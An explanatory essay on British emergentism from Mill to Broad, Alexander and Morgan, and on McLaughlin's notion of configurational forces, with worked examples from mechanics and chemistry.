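# Configurational forces: what the British emergentists claimed, what quantum chemistry did to the claim, and what follows for AI goals

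## What problem were the British emergentists trying to solve?

British emergentism is a tradition in philosophy that began with John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* in 1843 and produced its last major book, C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, in 1925. The emergentists held that a stone, a spoonful of salt and a dog all consist entirely of matter. They also held that complete knowledge of the particles, taken on their own, would not let anyone work out what the dog does or even what the salt does, though the claim about salt sounds odd today. McLaughlin (1992) named the tradition in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008). He reads it as a theory of the special sciences, meaning chemistry, biology, psychology and any other science that deals with only some kinds of thing. On this reading, the emergentists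 were trying to explain why chemists and physiologists need laws of their own if everything consists of one sort of stuff.

### Mechanists and vitalists

That question came out of an older dispute about living bodies. Mechanists held that an organism is a machine. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes thought that animals and the human body differed from artificial machines only in complexity. Vitalists replied that matter in motion could not explain growth, perception or life, so living things must contain something non-physical or obey principles of their own.

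Experiments repeatedly changed the debate between the two camps, as Bechtel and Richardson (1998) describe in *Vitalism*. Chemists such as Jacob Berzelius counted fermentation as ordinary chemistry, a simple case of decomposition. Then in 1858 Louis Pasteur showed that it happens only where living cells are present, and concluded that it was a "vital action". The vitalists' strongest evidence came from embryos. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a dividing frog's egg with a hot needle, and in about a fifth of his trials the surviving cell grew into half an embryo, much as one would expect if the egg were a machine that had lost half its parts. In 1891 Hans Driesch instead separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg and kept both alive, and each grew into a smaller but complete early embryo. Driesch eventually decided that a controlling agent, which he called an entelechy,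 directs development. The French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed an *élan vital*, a life impulse that overcomes the resistance of inert matter. According to McLaughlin (2003), in *Vitalism and emergence*, interest in Driesch's work lasted well into the 1930s.

Most people now use "vitalism" to mean a belief in added agents of this kind, but Wolfe (2022) argues in *Vitalism* that this description fits Driesch and misdescribes vitalists in general. In 1842, for example, the chemist Justus Liebig put the vital force on a par with gravity, as a property that bodies show "when their elementary particles are combined in a certain arrangement or form". His view was already close to emergentism, a year before Mill's book.

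A philosopher could reasonably dislike both mechanism and vitalism. The mechanists were far from keeping their promise, since nobody could derive the properties of water from those of hydrogen and oxygen, let alone the growth of a tadpole. The vitalists had a name for what was missing but, as Bechtel and Richardson judge, no definite predictions. The emergentists agreed with the vitalists that the mechanists had left something out, but wanted to account for it without adding an extra ingredient.

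C. Lloyd Morgan was the bluntest of the emergentists in rejecting both mechanism and vitalism. In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), he called his doctrine "a continued protest against mechanical interpretation", because a mechanist treats a chemical compound as merely a more complicated mixture. He was just as firm against the vitalists' entelechies. If we are to talk of vitalism, he asked, why not also of crystalism, moleculism and atomism? Morgan held that new properties arrive with every new kind of atom and molecule, long before there is any life. Nobody supposes that a spirit enters carbon and sulphur when they combine, so the novelty of living things needs no spirit either. (Morgan did believe in God, but as the ground of the whole process, never as a cause that intervenes at particular points.) Chemistry therefore mattered much more to the emergentists than their interest in life and mind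 suggests, because it was their evidence that a whole can have properties nobody could foresee, without any added ingredient.

### Mill's two kinds of law

The idea that chemistry works this way came from one chapter of Mill's book, and the chapter starts from mechanics. A force is a push or a pull with a strength and a direction. When several forces act on the same object, their joint effect is their vector sum, which depends on their directions as well as their strengths. If one person pushes a crate north across ice with a force of 30 newtons while another pushes it east with 40, the pushes can be drawn as two arrows, end to end and at right angles. The line from start to finish gives the total force, which by Pythagoras is √(30² + 40²) = 50 newtons, in a direction somewhat nearer east than north.

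In *Of the Composition of Causes*, Mill observed that when two forces push a body, each has its full effect. The body ends up where it would have arrived if they had acted one after the other. The same holds when causes cancel. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, yet both have their full effect. Mill used the name "Composition of Causes" for every case in which the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. In such cases, anyone who knows what each cause does alone can calculate what any combination of them will do, including untried ones, which is why Mill called mechanics a deductive science.

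Mill thought that in chemistry the properties of a compound are not the sum of the properties of its ingredients. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Sugar of lead, a sweet and poisonous salt, does not taste like the sum of acetic acid and lead. Two liquids, mixed in the right proportions, may turn at once into a solid, where simple addition would give a larger amount of liquid. In such cases the regularities that held for the ingredients stop and new ones begin, so a chemist has to make the compound to find out what it is like. Mill saw living bodies as a more extreme case of the same thing. The tongue consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances, and nobody who knew only about those could predict that it would be able to taste.

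Mill called the laws of these new effects "heteropathic". McLaughlin says Mill called additive laws "homopathic", though the 1859 printing of the chapter has only "heteropathic". Both terms are useful anyway. The rule for the two pushes on the crate is homopathic, while the law that hydrogen and oxygen form a liquid that puts out fires is heteropathic.

Mill qualified the distinction in ways that his successors did not always repeat. He said that heteropathic laws never replace all the laws of a compound's elements. The weight of a compound, for example, is still the sum of the weights of its elements, and Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that without this one exception chemists would probably never have arrived at the notion of composition. Heteropathic laws can also be added together, so a few simple laws of life might account for very complicated facts of life. He even expected chemistry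 to become deductive one day. Chemists had already found some fixed relations between compounds and their elements, such as the law of definite proportions (a given compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight). More such laws might let a chemist foresee a new compound before making it.

This last hope is consistent with Mill's claim that the laws of life "will never be deducible from the mere laws of the ingredients". He allowed that someone could deduce a compound's behaviour from the laws of its ingredients together with further laws about what happens when ingredients of this kind combine. Those further laws would be extra facts about the world, which people would have to learn by observation.

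Mill's examples show that many effects are not sums of what the parts do separately, but they don't show that such effects fail to follow from the parts by some other general rule. The magnifying power of a simple telescope, for instance, is not the sum of what its two lenses do separately, yet an optician can calculate it by dividing one focal length by the other. If chemists had a rule of that sort for atoms, the properties of water would be non-additive and still deducible. Mill's examples could show only that nobody had found such a rule, not whether one existed.

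### The word "emergent" and the people who used it

Mill never spoke of emergence. The critic and amateur physiologist George Henry Lewes supplied the word, as a contrast to the "resultant" of mechanics. A resultant, for Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage from his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875), is a sum or difference of forces, and one can trace the contribution of each component in it. An emergent arises from causes of unlike kinds, and there the trace gives out. Add heat to heat and the outcome is measurable, more heat. Add heat to different substances, and one expands, another melts, another crystallises, another decomposes. (Bedau and Humphreys find the word already in the volume of 1874, so the usual date may be a year late.)

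Lewes meant the label "emergent" to be provisional, at least for water. Some day, he wrote, "we shall be able to express the unseen process in a mathematical formula"; until then water counts as an emergent. Used this way, the word describes a gap in chemists' knowledge. Later emergentists used it for something they took to be true of nature itself, whatever anyone knows. The difference matters because a new theory fills gaps in knowledge without changing how nature works.

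McLaughlin names six main works in the tradition. The first three are Mill's *System of Logic*, the *Logic* (1870) of the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, and Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind*. The other three, which followed after a gap of more than forty years, are Samuel Alexander's *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920); Morgan's *Emergent Evolution*, which he first gave as lectures at St Andrews in 1922; and Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, the most careful of the six.

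### Levels, reduction and causal closure

The British emergentists pictured nature as a series of levels of organisation: physical, chemical, biological and psychological. Things at each higher level consist wholly of things from the levels below, but have some properties that the lower things lack. A cat, for example, falls like any other object of its mass (physics), its blood takes up oxygen (chemistry), it digests food (biology), and it remembers where the food is kept (psychology). The emergentists accepted that one material thing does all of this. They asked whether the facts at each level follow from the facts at the levels below.

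Anyone who says that they do follow is claiming a reduction. On the standard view that Bedau and Humphreys give, reducing a phenomenon means explaining it in terms of more fundamental ones. For example, air molecules strike the inside of a bicycle tyre, and the pressure follows from their number, mass and speed, so nobody needs a separate law of tyre pressure. The emergentists thought that chemical bonding, breathing in animals and the workings of memory could not be reduced in this way.

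Causal closure is the thesis that physical causes and laws fix every physical effect, so far as anything fixes it. It concerns causes, whereas reduction concerns explanation. When someone lifts a cup, the cup rises because fingers pull on it, the fingers pull because muscle fibres shorten, and the fibres shorten because nerves release a chemical. If closure is true, tracing these causes back never leads to a push from outside physics, such as the one Driesch's entelechy would give. An emergentist posits no entelechies, but may still conflict with closure. If a living body makes its own particles move in ways that no law of simpler matter covers, then the laws of simpler matter do not fix where those particles go.

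### What anyone knew about chemical bonds in 1923

The emergentists' case rested heavily on chemistry, particularly on why atoms stick together in some combinations and not in others. For most of the period nobody knew why. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron only around 1897. In 1909 the physical chemist Walther Nernst reviewed some forty years of work on the nature of the bond and found no answer "which really tells us anything more than we can see with our own eyes". He thought it reasonably certain that chemists should admit, besides electrical forces, another natural force somewhat like gravity. McLaughlin rightly emphasizes this passage, since it shows that a respected scientist also suspected that chemistry had forces of its own.

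Over the next decade chemists made real but limited progress. In 1916, as the Science History Institute's *Gilbert Newton Lewis* recounts, the American chemist Lewis proposed that a chemical bond is a pair of electrons that two atoms share. Irving Langmuir turned the proposal into an equation in *The Structure of Atoms and the Octet Theory of Valence* (1919), and claimed that it held, with very few exceptions, for all compounds of the first twenty elements. For example, oxygen has six outer electrons and tends towards eight, and each hydrogen atom has one to share, so one oxygen atom combines with two hydrogens to form water. But counting electrons doesn't explain why sharing them should hold atoms together, when electrons repel one another, and it provides no way to calculate the strength of the bond.

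Physicists had a theory of the atom that should have filled this gap, but its calculations went wrong once an atom had two electrons. Niels Bohr's model, in which electrons circle the nucleus only on certain orbits, had succeeded with hydrogen. In lectures at Göttingen in June 1922, he used it to explain the pattern of the periodic table by the electrons in each atom's outermost shell, an explanation that survives in outline today. But when Max Born and Werner Heisenberg applied the model to helium in 1923, they concluded, in a passage that *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) quotes, that a consistent treatment "leads to wrong values for the energy terms".

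The simplest of all bonds went no better. The hydrogen molecule ion is two hydrogen nuclei with a single electron to hold them together, so there is not even a second electron to complicate matters. *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) tells how Wolfgang Pauli classified the possible orbits and could find no stable lowest state, which would mean that the ion falls apart. Experiments a few years later showed that it is stable, with an energy of −1.20 rydbergs. (A hydrogen atom on its own has −1, so the bond is worth about a fifth of the energy it takes to strip a hydrogen atom of its electron.)

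Morgan knew the electron picture in outline. In his lectures he described the elements as differing by one added electron at a time, and asked whether each family of elements does not also have characters that go beyond the number of electrons. Broad knew some chemistry from working in a chemical laboratory for the Ministry of Munitions during the First World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*. His 1923 Tarner Lectures at Trinity College, Cambridge, became *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. McLaughlin reports that Broad and Alexander both considered the possibility that the properties of electrons would one day explain the chemical bond, and left it open.

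## What exactly did Broad, Alexander and Morgan claim about chemical and living wholes?

Broad could leave open whether electrons would one day explain the chemical bond because he was mainly trying to say what it would mean for a compound to be emergent. He thought it was up to scientists to find out whether any compound is emergent. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) set out the possible views in a chapter called "Mechanism and its Alternatives", so that people with the relevant knowledge would "know exactly what we want them to discuss". He reused earlier papers in the book, presumably including *Mechanical explanation and its alternatives* (1919), and he borrowed the adjective "emergent" from Alexander and Morgan.

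Broad thought that anyone who asks whether life is ultimately different from chemistry should also ask whether chemistry is ultimately different from mechanics. Living things behave differently from lifeless ones, but substances that react with each other also behave quite differently from billiard balls that merely collide, and silver dissolves in nitric acid while gold doesn't. He expected the chemical question to help with the biological one, so he thought mechanists and vitalists had begun their quarrel in the wrong place.

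### Two kinds of mechanism

The most extreme form of mechanism is what Broad called Pure Mechanism. A world fits it on four conditions:

- There is only one kind of stuff, and all its particles are exactly alike except in position and motion.
- The only fundamental kind of change is change of position.
- A single law covers how particles influence each other, and it connects them in pairs.
- A single, simple rule of composition gives the behaviour of any group of particles from the influences that its members would have on each other in pairs.

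Newton's theory of gravity almost fits. Any two particles attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find the pull of a thousand particles on one, a physicist calculates each pull separately and adds them as vectors, like the two pushes on the crate. The pull between two particles stays the same when others are present, so the law for one pair and the rule for adding are enough to calculate the gravitational forces in a galaxy.

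Even the physics of Broad's day did not fit the ideal of Pure Mechanism. The electrical theory of matter had two kinds of particle, protons and electrons. Nobody could reduce the laws of electromagnetism to simple pushes and pulls along the line between two particles, and physicists still had to treat gravity separately. Its failure to fit was therefore hardly evidence for emergence in chemistry.

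Broad therefore defined a milder view, which he called simply "mechanistic", and this is the view that emergentists deny. A theory of some whole is mechanistic if anyone could, in theory, deduce what the whole does from sufficient knowledge of how its parts behave in isolation or in simpler wholes. A biologist who thinks the chemical elements are ultimately different kinds of stuff can still be a mechanist about frogs.

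### The definition of emergence

Broad distinguished three explanations for why one kind of thing behaves differently from another. The first is that one of them contains a special component. Silver chloride behaves differently from common salt because it has silver where salt has sodium. The other two explanations attribute the difference wholly to how the components are arranged. Broad called the explanation mechanism if someone could in theory deduce what the arrangement does, and emergence if nobody could. Chemists already knew that arrangement matters. Acetone and propionaldehyde each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, but they react very differently because the oxygen sits on the middle carbon in acetone and on an end carbon in propionaldehyde.

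The formal definition concerns a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R, which Broad wrote as R(A, B, C). For water, A and B could be hydrogen atoms, C an oxygen atom, and R the way they join. To call the characteristic properties of such a whole emergent is to make these claims:

1. There are wholes of the form R(A, B, C).
2. Every whole with parts of the same kinds, in the same kind of relation, has those properties. Any water anywhere behaves like water.
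3. A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is different, as hydrogen does in ammonia and oxygen in rust.
4. The properties "cannot, even in theory, be deduced from the most complete knowledge" of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of the form R(A, B, C).

A mechanist accepts everything here except the last claim, so both sides agree that the parts and their arrangement fix the characteristic behaviour of the whole. The words "even in theory" separate this claim from Lewes's, since for Lewes water would be emergent only until someone found the formula.

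The definition needs its reference to other wholes because Broad held that nobody can predict what any whole will do from its separate parts alone, even in mechanics. Suppose one tap alone puts ten litres a minute into a tank and another alone puts in fifteen. Together they may not put in twenty-five. If they draw on the same pipe, each may deliver less than it did alone. If one runs hot and the other cold, the total will differ slightly even if each delivers what it did alone, because the volume changes when hot and cold water mix.

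The same is true of forces. Physicists learned by experiment that two forces at an angle move a body along their vector sum, and neither force's law implies this. Broad also followed Bertrand Russell in holding that a vector sum is not a sum in the ordinary sense. A velocity of 5 miles an hour does not literally contain a velocity of 3 in one direction and a velocity of 4 at right angles to it. Mill had said that each of two forces has its full effect. Broad accepted only that the outcome is a fairly simple mathematical function of what each force would have done by itself.

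When people seem to predict a whole from its parts alone, they are also relying on a rule they found by examining other wholes, which links the behaviour of those wholes to the behaviour of their parts. They assume the rule will hold again, and the assumption is so familiar that they no longer notice it. If the definition of emergence did not mention other wholes, the joint effect of two people pushing a crate would count as emergent, because nobody could deduce it from each push alone. The definition does mention them, so the effect counts as mechanical, because anyone can learn the vector rule from other pairs of forces.

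On this account, mechanics differs from chemistry in how widely its laws of composition apply. Physicists had checked the vector rule in wholes of very different make-up, size and complexity, so they could apply it to a new one with some confidence. Chemists' laws covered less. For example, a compound that contains carbon, two oxygens and a hydrogen in a certain grouping is acidic, and the properties of a family of chlorine compounds might change in a regular way when bromine or iodine replaces the chlorine. Chemists had to find each such law by comparing compounds, usually by changing one constituent and holding the rest fixed, and some laws might cover only a single substance. Broad treated deducibility as a matter of yes or no, but on his own account the answer depends on whether a law learned from other cases covers the one in question.

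### Silver chloride and the clock

Broad's main example of a law that covers a single substance was silver chloride. He said its properties are "completely determined" by those of silver and chlorine, because whenever they combine in the right proportions and relations the result has those properties, and nothing else does. But he thought the law connecting the compound with its elements was, so far as anyone knew in 1925, "unique and ultimate".

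He meant that nobody can get the law by putting the values for silver and chlorine into a general formula for all compounds, as one puts perpendicular forces of 30 and 40 newtons into the vector rule and gets 50, or by combining a law for all silver compounds with a law for all chlorine compounds. In his view, a chemist could have discovered the law only by studying silver chloride itself, and can extend it only to other samples of silver chloride. A familiar demonstration, not Broad's own, shows how little the related compounds help. Silver nitrate and common salt both dissolve in water, but when the two solutions are mixed, silver chloride drops out as a white solid.

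English spelling is a rough parallel for how parts could determine everything about a whole even if no one could work out the whole from them. The letters of "cat", in that order, determine what the word means, and every copy of the word means the same. But someone who didn't know the word couldn't work out its meaning by studying the same letters in "act" and "tack", because there is no general rule for getting from letters to meanings.

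A clock is the opposite case. Someone who has never seen one can predict exactly what it will do from a description of how its springs, wheels and pendulum fit together and some knowledge of motion, springs and rigid bodies. They can get that knowledge by studying things other than clocks.

Broad offered two descriptions of the chemical case and thought it made little practical difference which one a chemist chose. On the first, silver has countless "latent" properties, each of which appears only in the presence of a particular other element, so nobody knows all of silver's properties until they have combined it with everything else. On the second, chemists may know all the properties of the elements but have no general principle for compounding them. Which description is right matters more to someone asking whether emergence brings new forces into nature.

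Broad repeated the words "so far as we know" throughout this part of the chapter. He said that he could give no conclusive example of emergence, since people still disputed whether the theory applied to anything. He thought it "very probable" that atoms differ only in the number and arrangement of their charged particles. If the same laws governed those particles in every arrangement, anyone with enough mathematics could deduce all of chemistry. He claimed only that chemistry was the most plausible example of emergence.

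### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

To clarify what "in theory" excludes, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If the mechanistic theory of chemistry is true, the archangel can work out which elements will combine, in what proportions, and how stable the compounds will be, without observing any samples. If the emergent theory is true, the archangel, like anyone else, would have to observe some silver chloride to learn how it behaves.

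Broad then asked what the archangel could find out about ammonia if the mechanistic theory were true. Nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of them. The product has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and is a gas that dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. The archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. He could predict at most that certain changes would take place in the lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. He could not know that a smell would accompany those changes, or that it would be this particular smell, unless someone told him or he smelled ammonia himself.

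Broad supported the point with colour. We can describe a motion nobody has seen by giving its direction and speed, but nobody could have formed the concept of sky-blue without seeing it, however long they had thought about colour in general or about other shades. So even someone who knew which vibrations go with every other shade could not predict the shade that goes with a new vibration. Broad called laws that connect physical events with such qualities "trans-physical" and held that they are necessarily emergent.

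This argument is about experience and doesn't support emergence in chemistry. The archangel could predict what ammonia does to a person's nerves. If physiology is mechanistic too, he could also predict that she will screw up her face, step back and say "ammonia", because these are all movements. He could not predict what the ammonia smells like to her. Broad noted that breathing is a movement too, and that we may never be able to deduce it from what happens in lifeless things. But we can predict the movements of some complicated wholes, such as clocks, so nobody can prove that breathing is emergent. It is always possible that a law about movements seems emergent only because we don't know the fine structure or our mathematics is poor. Broad thought this could be true of silver chloride but not of the smell of ammonia. A new theory of the atom could therefore overturn his best chemical example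 without affecting his argument about smells.

### Orders and the laws between them

Broad called the emergentists' levels "orders". He thought that if there is emergence, each higher order has some properties that nobody could deduce from the order below. Intra-ordinal laws connect properties within one order. A trans-ordinal law connects two neighbouring orders. It is the irreducible fact that when things of the lower order combine in certain proportions and arrangements, the whole has certain new properties.

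He sorted the properties of anything in a higher order into three classes, and illustrated them with living bodies:

| Broad's name | What it covers | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate characteristics | new at this order, and not deducible from below | the power of reproduction, perhaps |
| Reducible characteristics | found only at this order, but deducible from below | much of what the heart does in beating |
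| Ordinally neutral properties | shared with lower orders | mass, and the conservation of energy |

An emergentist can therefore accept that much about a living body follows from physics and chemistry. The claim is only that some things about it do not, and we have to find out which by experiment.

Broad expected scientists to suspect trans-ordinal laws of being superstitious. He replied that once they discover such a law, they can use it like any other to make predictions, suggest experiments and control things. Its only peculiarity, he said, is that nobody can discover it before observing an instance of the higher order. He also argued that physiology could progress without assuming mechanism, as chemistry had. Chemistry became a large and reliable science long before the electron theory, partly through the work of people who scoffed at the idea that all elements consist of one kind of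 stuff.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks science needs mechanism, but it is not evidence that mechanism is false, and Broad did not claim it was. He called the unity that mechanism promises a "magnificent ideal", "certainly much more nearly true than anyone could possibly have suspected", and granted that people who pursued it had found many connections they would otherwise have missed. He worried that they would also ignore or distort facts that did not fit.

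### Emergent and Substantial Vitalism

Broad regarded a living body as a second-order compound, made of other compounds. He thought nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine, and that it might likewise be impossible to predict how a living body behaves, even if we knew exactly how its chemicals behave in test tubes. He called this possibility Emergent Vitalism. It requires no special ingredient, and it is consistent with the body's chemical make-up and structure completely determining what it does.

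Substantial Vitalism, by contrast, holds that living things contain a special component, the entelechy. With some hesitation, Broad classed Driesch as a Substantial Vitalist and the physiologist J. S. Haldane as an Emergent Vitalist.

Broad took the entelechy seriously enough to look first for respectable parallels in chemistry. Nobody can isolate an entelechy, but chemists had recognised some elements before they could isolate them, and groups of atoms such as CH₃, which could not exist on their own, were essential to chemical explanations. An entelechy is also supposed to direct the matter that enters the body, which has a faint parallel in benzene, where a group already attached to the ring makes it easy to attach others in some positions and hard in others.

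Broad thought that the parallels failed at three points. Chemists had isolated plenty of other elements, so it was reasonable for them to suspect a new one, but nobody had ever isolated anything like an entelechy. Chemists also know what CH₃ consists of and can move it from one compound to another to see how the properties change, whereas nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse and watch the corpse revive. Finally, an entelechy may not be in space, so it is hard to know what it means to call a living body a compound of an entelechy and some matter.

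Broad also objected to the argument that organisms must have entelechies because they look designed. He argued that a mind able to design a body would need to know more about matter than any physiologist does and have superhuman skill in mathematics and construction, so it would have to be a god rather than the very humble sort of mind people imagine an entelechy to be.

Broad rejected Substantial Vitalism on these grounds, and thought that most of its supporters had overlooked the emergent alternative. He found it much harder to choose between Emergent Vitalism and mechanism about life. He saw no strong argument either way from how an organism works alone, but the origin of organisms decided him in favor of Emergent Vitalism. Every machine whose history we know goes back to a designer, so he argued that a biologist who says organisms are machines should, to be consistent, say that somebody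 designed the first ones. An emergentist can say instead that organisms are not machines, and that matter naturally tends to form organisms as part of a general tendency for things of one order to combine into things of the next.

This is the weakest argument in the chapter. Broad leaves out natural selection, which can build elaborate organs from simple beginnings without a designer. Selection needs something that already reproduces, so the first living thing remains a problem, but a much smaller one than a whole animal that arises all at once. The emergentist's answer relies on a natural tendency that Broad admitted was very vague and left to scientists to work out. He wrote that, on the whole, Emergent Vitalism was "distinctly to be preferred".

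### Natural piety

Alexander and Morgan were less interested in definitions than in the right attitude to what emerges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander*, Alexander developed his system in the Gifford Lectures of 1917 and 1918 and corresponded at length with both Morgan and Broad. In *The Order of Qualities*, a chapter of *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he started from a world of pure motion in space and time. As motions form more complex groupings, new qualities appear, among them matter, colour, life and mind. Why a given grouping has the quality it has "admits no explanation". One can call this a brute fact, but Alexander preferred to accept it with "natural piety", Wordsworth's phrase for reverence towards nature. According to *Samuel Alexander*, he held this piety to be the mark of the true investigator. Broad called natural piety "philosophic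 jam", which helps people to swallow differences that they cannot explain.

Alexander was more cautious about particular sciences than this suggests. He wasn't sure whether chemistry forms a level of its own, and left that to the experts. He thought that a living process is also a physical and chemical one, and that scientists could describe it completely in physical and chemical terms once they knew the whole pattern of processes in the organism. Like Broad, he saw no need for an entelechy, because he thought the plan of that pattern directs the organism. He considered biology a separate science because someone who applies physics and chemistry piece by piece may miss the pattern.

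Alexander also had a counterpart to Broad's archangel, a calculator who knows the state of the universe at one instant and the law by which it changes. This calculator could work out where everything will be at any later time, but could not say what qualities the arrangements will have "unless he lived to observe them". He would predict every movement correctly, including those of living bodies, whereas Broad's archangel would fail to do so if chemistry were emergent. In effect, Alexander extended Broad's point about the smell of ammonia to every level, so that life stands to chemistry roughly as the smell stands to the molecule. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that each new level has "its special laws of behaviour", because it is not obvious what such laws would add if the calculator can already predict all the movements.

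Morgan adopted Alexander's phrase but claimed more. His chemical example in the opening lecture of *Emergent Evolution* (*Lecture I. Emergence* in the Gifford Archives) is carbon bisulphide. Like Mill, he treated the weight as a simple sum (two sulphurs at 32 and one carbon at 12 make 76), and he counted various other properties as emergent. (The compound is a volatile liquid, though carbon and sulphur are both solids.) He thought that every emergent comes with resultants, but that some resultants occur without emergents.

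Morgan's account of why emergents are unpredictable is looser than Broad's. He argued that someone whose experience was confined to one level of events could not predict what is new at the next, because the relations it depends on do not exist yet. But a good enough mechanic could have predicted the first clock before anyone had seen one. Morgan also described mechanism loosely, as interpretation by "algebraical summation", and even two forces at an angle would fail that test.

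Morgan made the strongest claims about how the levels affect each other. Higher events "involve" lower ones, since there is no mind without life and no life without a physical basis. But the lower events also "depend" on the higher. When life is present, the physical events in a body run a different course than they would without it, and he believed that the evidence supported this. He called a new kind of relation "effective" if its presence makes such a difference. The relation among the parts of a clock also passes this test, because the parts move differently once assembled. Morgan needed a reason to think that the difference in living bodies is of another kind, and he did not supply one.

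Morgan anticipated the question of why he talked so awkwardly about "relatedness" when he could have said that life is a new force. He answered that the word "force" is ambiguous. When physicists speak of the force of cohesion, he said, they mean only that certain changes occur when certain things stand in certain relations. But many of their readers imagine an agency that makes the things cohere, and would go on to imagine a vital force that makes organisms live. Morgan wanted no such agencies in science, so he avoided the word. He still held that living matter moves in ways that physics and chemistry cannot adequately account for.

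## What is a configurational force, and did the emergentists believe in them?

Morgan avoided the word "force", but anyone who holds that living matter moves in ways physics and chemistry cannot account for has to say what makes it move that way. McLaughlin answered on the emergentists' behalf, starting from the premise, shared by mechanists and emergentists, that nothing happens unless some particles move. If atoms in a certain arrangement have a power nobody could deduce from the atoms, and this power affects how things move, then the arrangement must push or pull on particles in a way that its parts would not by themselves. McLaughlin called these pushes and pulls configurational forces.

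### The definition

A configurational force is a fundamental force that only certain arrangements of three or more particles can exert. In classical mechanics, gravity and electrical attraction are pair forces, which two particles exert on each other whatever else is present. They come from mass and charge, which single particles have. A configurational force would come from how the particles are arranged, which is not a property of any single particle.

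The word "fundamental" is essential because many ordinary forces need more than two particles. A water molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen end, which makes it a dipole. Suppose a dipole has charges of −1 and +1, one unit apart, and a third charge of +1 lies in line with them, 10 units from the negative end and 11 from the positive end. The negative end pulls with a force of 1/10² = 0.0100 and the positive end pushes with 1/11² = 0.0083, which leaves a pull of about 0.0017. At 20 and 21 units the pull is about 0.0002, less than a seventh of what it was, whereas the pull of a single charge would have dropped to a quarter.

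A dipole therefore follows a force law that no pair of charges follows. But we can calculate that law from the law for pairs of charges and the vector rule, so the force is a resultant. The same is true of van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between uncharged molecules. These include the London force, which acts even between atoms without a permanent dipole. Physicists need quantum mechanics to derive the London force, but the only force in the calculation is the electrical one. McLaughlin doesn't count any of these as configurational forces because they are electromagnetic in origin.

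### A force that needs three particles

It is easy to write down a law for a configurational force. Let three particles have the total potential energy

U = V(r₁₂) + V(r₂₃) + V(r₃₁) + W(r₁₂, r₂₃, r₃₁)

where r₁₂ is the distance between particles 1 and 2, and so on. V is the energy that two particles have because of the distance between them, and physicists can measure it with nothing else nearby. W is energy that the particles have only as a trio. It must shrink to nothing whenever one of the three is far from the other two, since any energy left over would belong to the remaining pair and so to V. One formula that meets this condition is W = k/(r₁₂r₂₃r₃₁), where k is a constant. The force on a particle in any direction is the rate at which U falls as the particle moves that way.

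Energy is conserved because the force is defined so that, when W drives the particles apart, they gain kinetic energy exactly as fast as U falls. This holds as long as U depends only on the particles' positions and not on time. Momentum is conserved because U depends only on the distances between the particles. Shifting all three particles a metre to the left changes no distance, so it doesn't change U. If the forces on the trio had a nonzero total, shifting the particles together in that direction would change U. The forces must therefore add up to zero, and the trio cannot accelerate itself as a whole.

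Even Newton's third law still holds. The force that W exerts on particle 1 divides into a push along the line from particle 2 and a push along the line from particle 3, and each of those particles receives an equal push in the opposite direction. The force law is peculiar only because the push between particles 1 and 2 depends on where particle 3 is.

McLaughlin reaches the same result by going through Newton's laws in turn. The laws describe how a force affects a body's motion, but they don't specify which forces exist. It also isn't odd for only some matter to exert a force, since physicists believed that many bodies had no charge when they first accepted the electrical force as fundamental. Configurational forces are compatible with determinism too, because someone predicting the future from the positions of all the particles would only have to know one more law.

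The conservation of energy did not worry the emergentists. Bain argued in 1870 that forces which appear only in certain arrangements need not violate it, because a particle could have potential energy that is released only when it enters the right arrangement, and Mill agreed. Broad thought that even a non-physical mind could act on a body without violating it. McLaughlin adds that relativity, which treats mass as a form of energy, does not change this. (He says that atoms become slightly heavier when they bond, but they give off energy and become slightly lighter.) Quantum mechanics does not rule out configurational forces either. Their energy would be an extra term in the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's total energy from which quantum mechanics computes its possible states. McLaughlin concludes that the emergentists' view was coherent, but that evidence, above all the quantum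 theory of the chemical bond, made it implausible.

### What a missing 0.37 would show

Suppose physicists find that any two particles of a certain kind repel each other with a force of 1/r², where r is the distance between them. They place three of these particles at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1. Each particle feels two pushes of 1, with an angle of 60° between them. Vector addition gives a total of 2 × cos 30° = √3, or about 1.73, pointing straight out from the centre of the triangle. The measured force is 2.10, which is 0.37 more than the calculation gives.

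The formula for W accounts for the force of 2.10 on each particle if k is 0.21. Each particle's two neighbours then push with a force of 1.21 instead of 1, and 1.21 × 1.73 is 2.10. Momentum and energy are still conserved. The three forces are equal and point outwards at 120° to one another, so they add up to zero. Bringing the particles together takes 3.21 units of work instead of the 3 that the pairs alone would require, and when released, they fly apart with 3.21 units of kinetic energy.

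The formula also makes a new prediction. If the sides of the triangle are 2, each particle should feel a force of about 0.46, whereas the pair forces alone would give 0.43. If measurements confirm this, the physicists have found a law that they could not have discovered by studying the particles one at a time or in pairs.

Before they call it a configurational force, they have to rule out other explanations. They may have the wrong law for pairs, which they can check by measuring each pair again in the same apparatus. There may also be a hidden component, such as a fourth particle at the centre that pushes each of the others outwards with 0.37. They can test for this by removing one of the three visible particles. If an extra push still acts on the remaining two, something else is there. If the extra push disappears whichever particle they remove, and returns whenever they complete the triangle,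 a hidden particle becomes hard to believe in. It would have to appear exactly when the triangle formed, and if nobody could isolate it, it would be as suspect as Driesch's entelechy.

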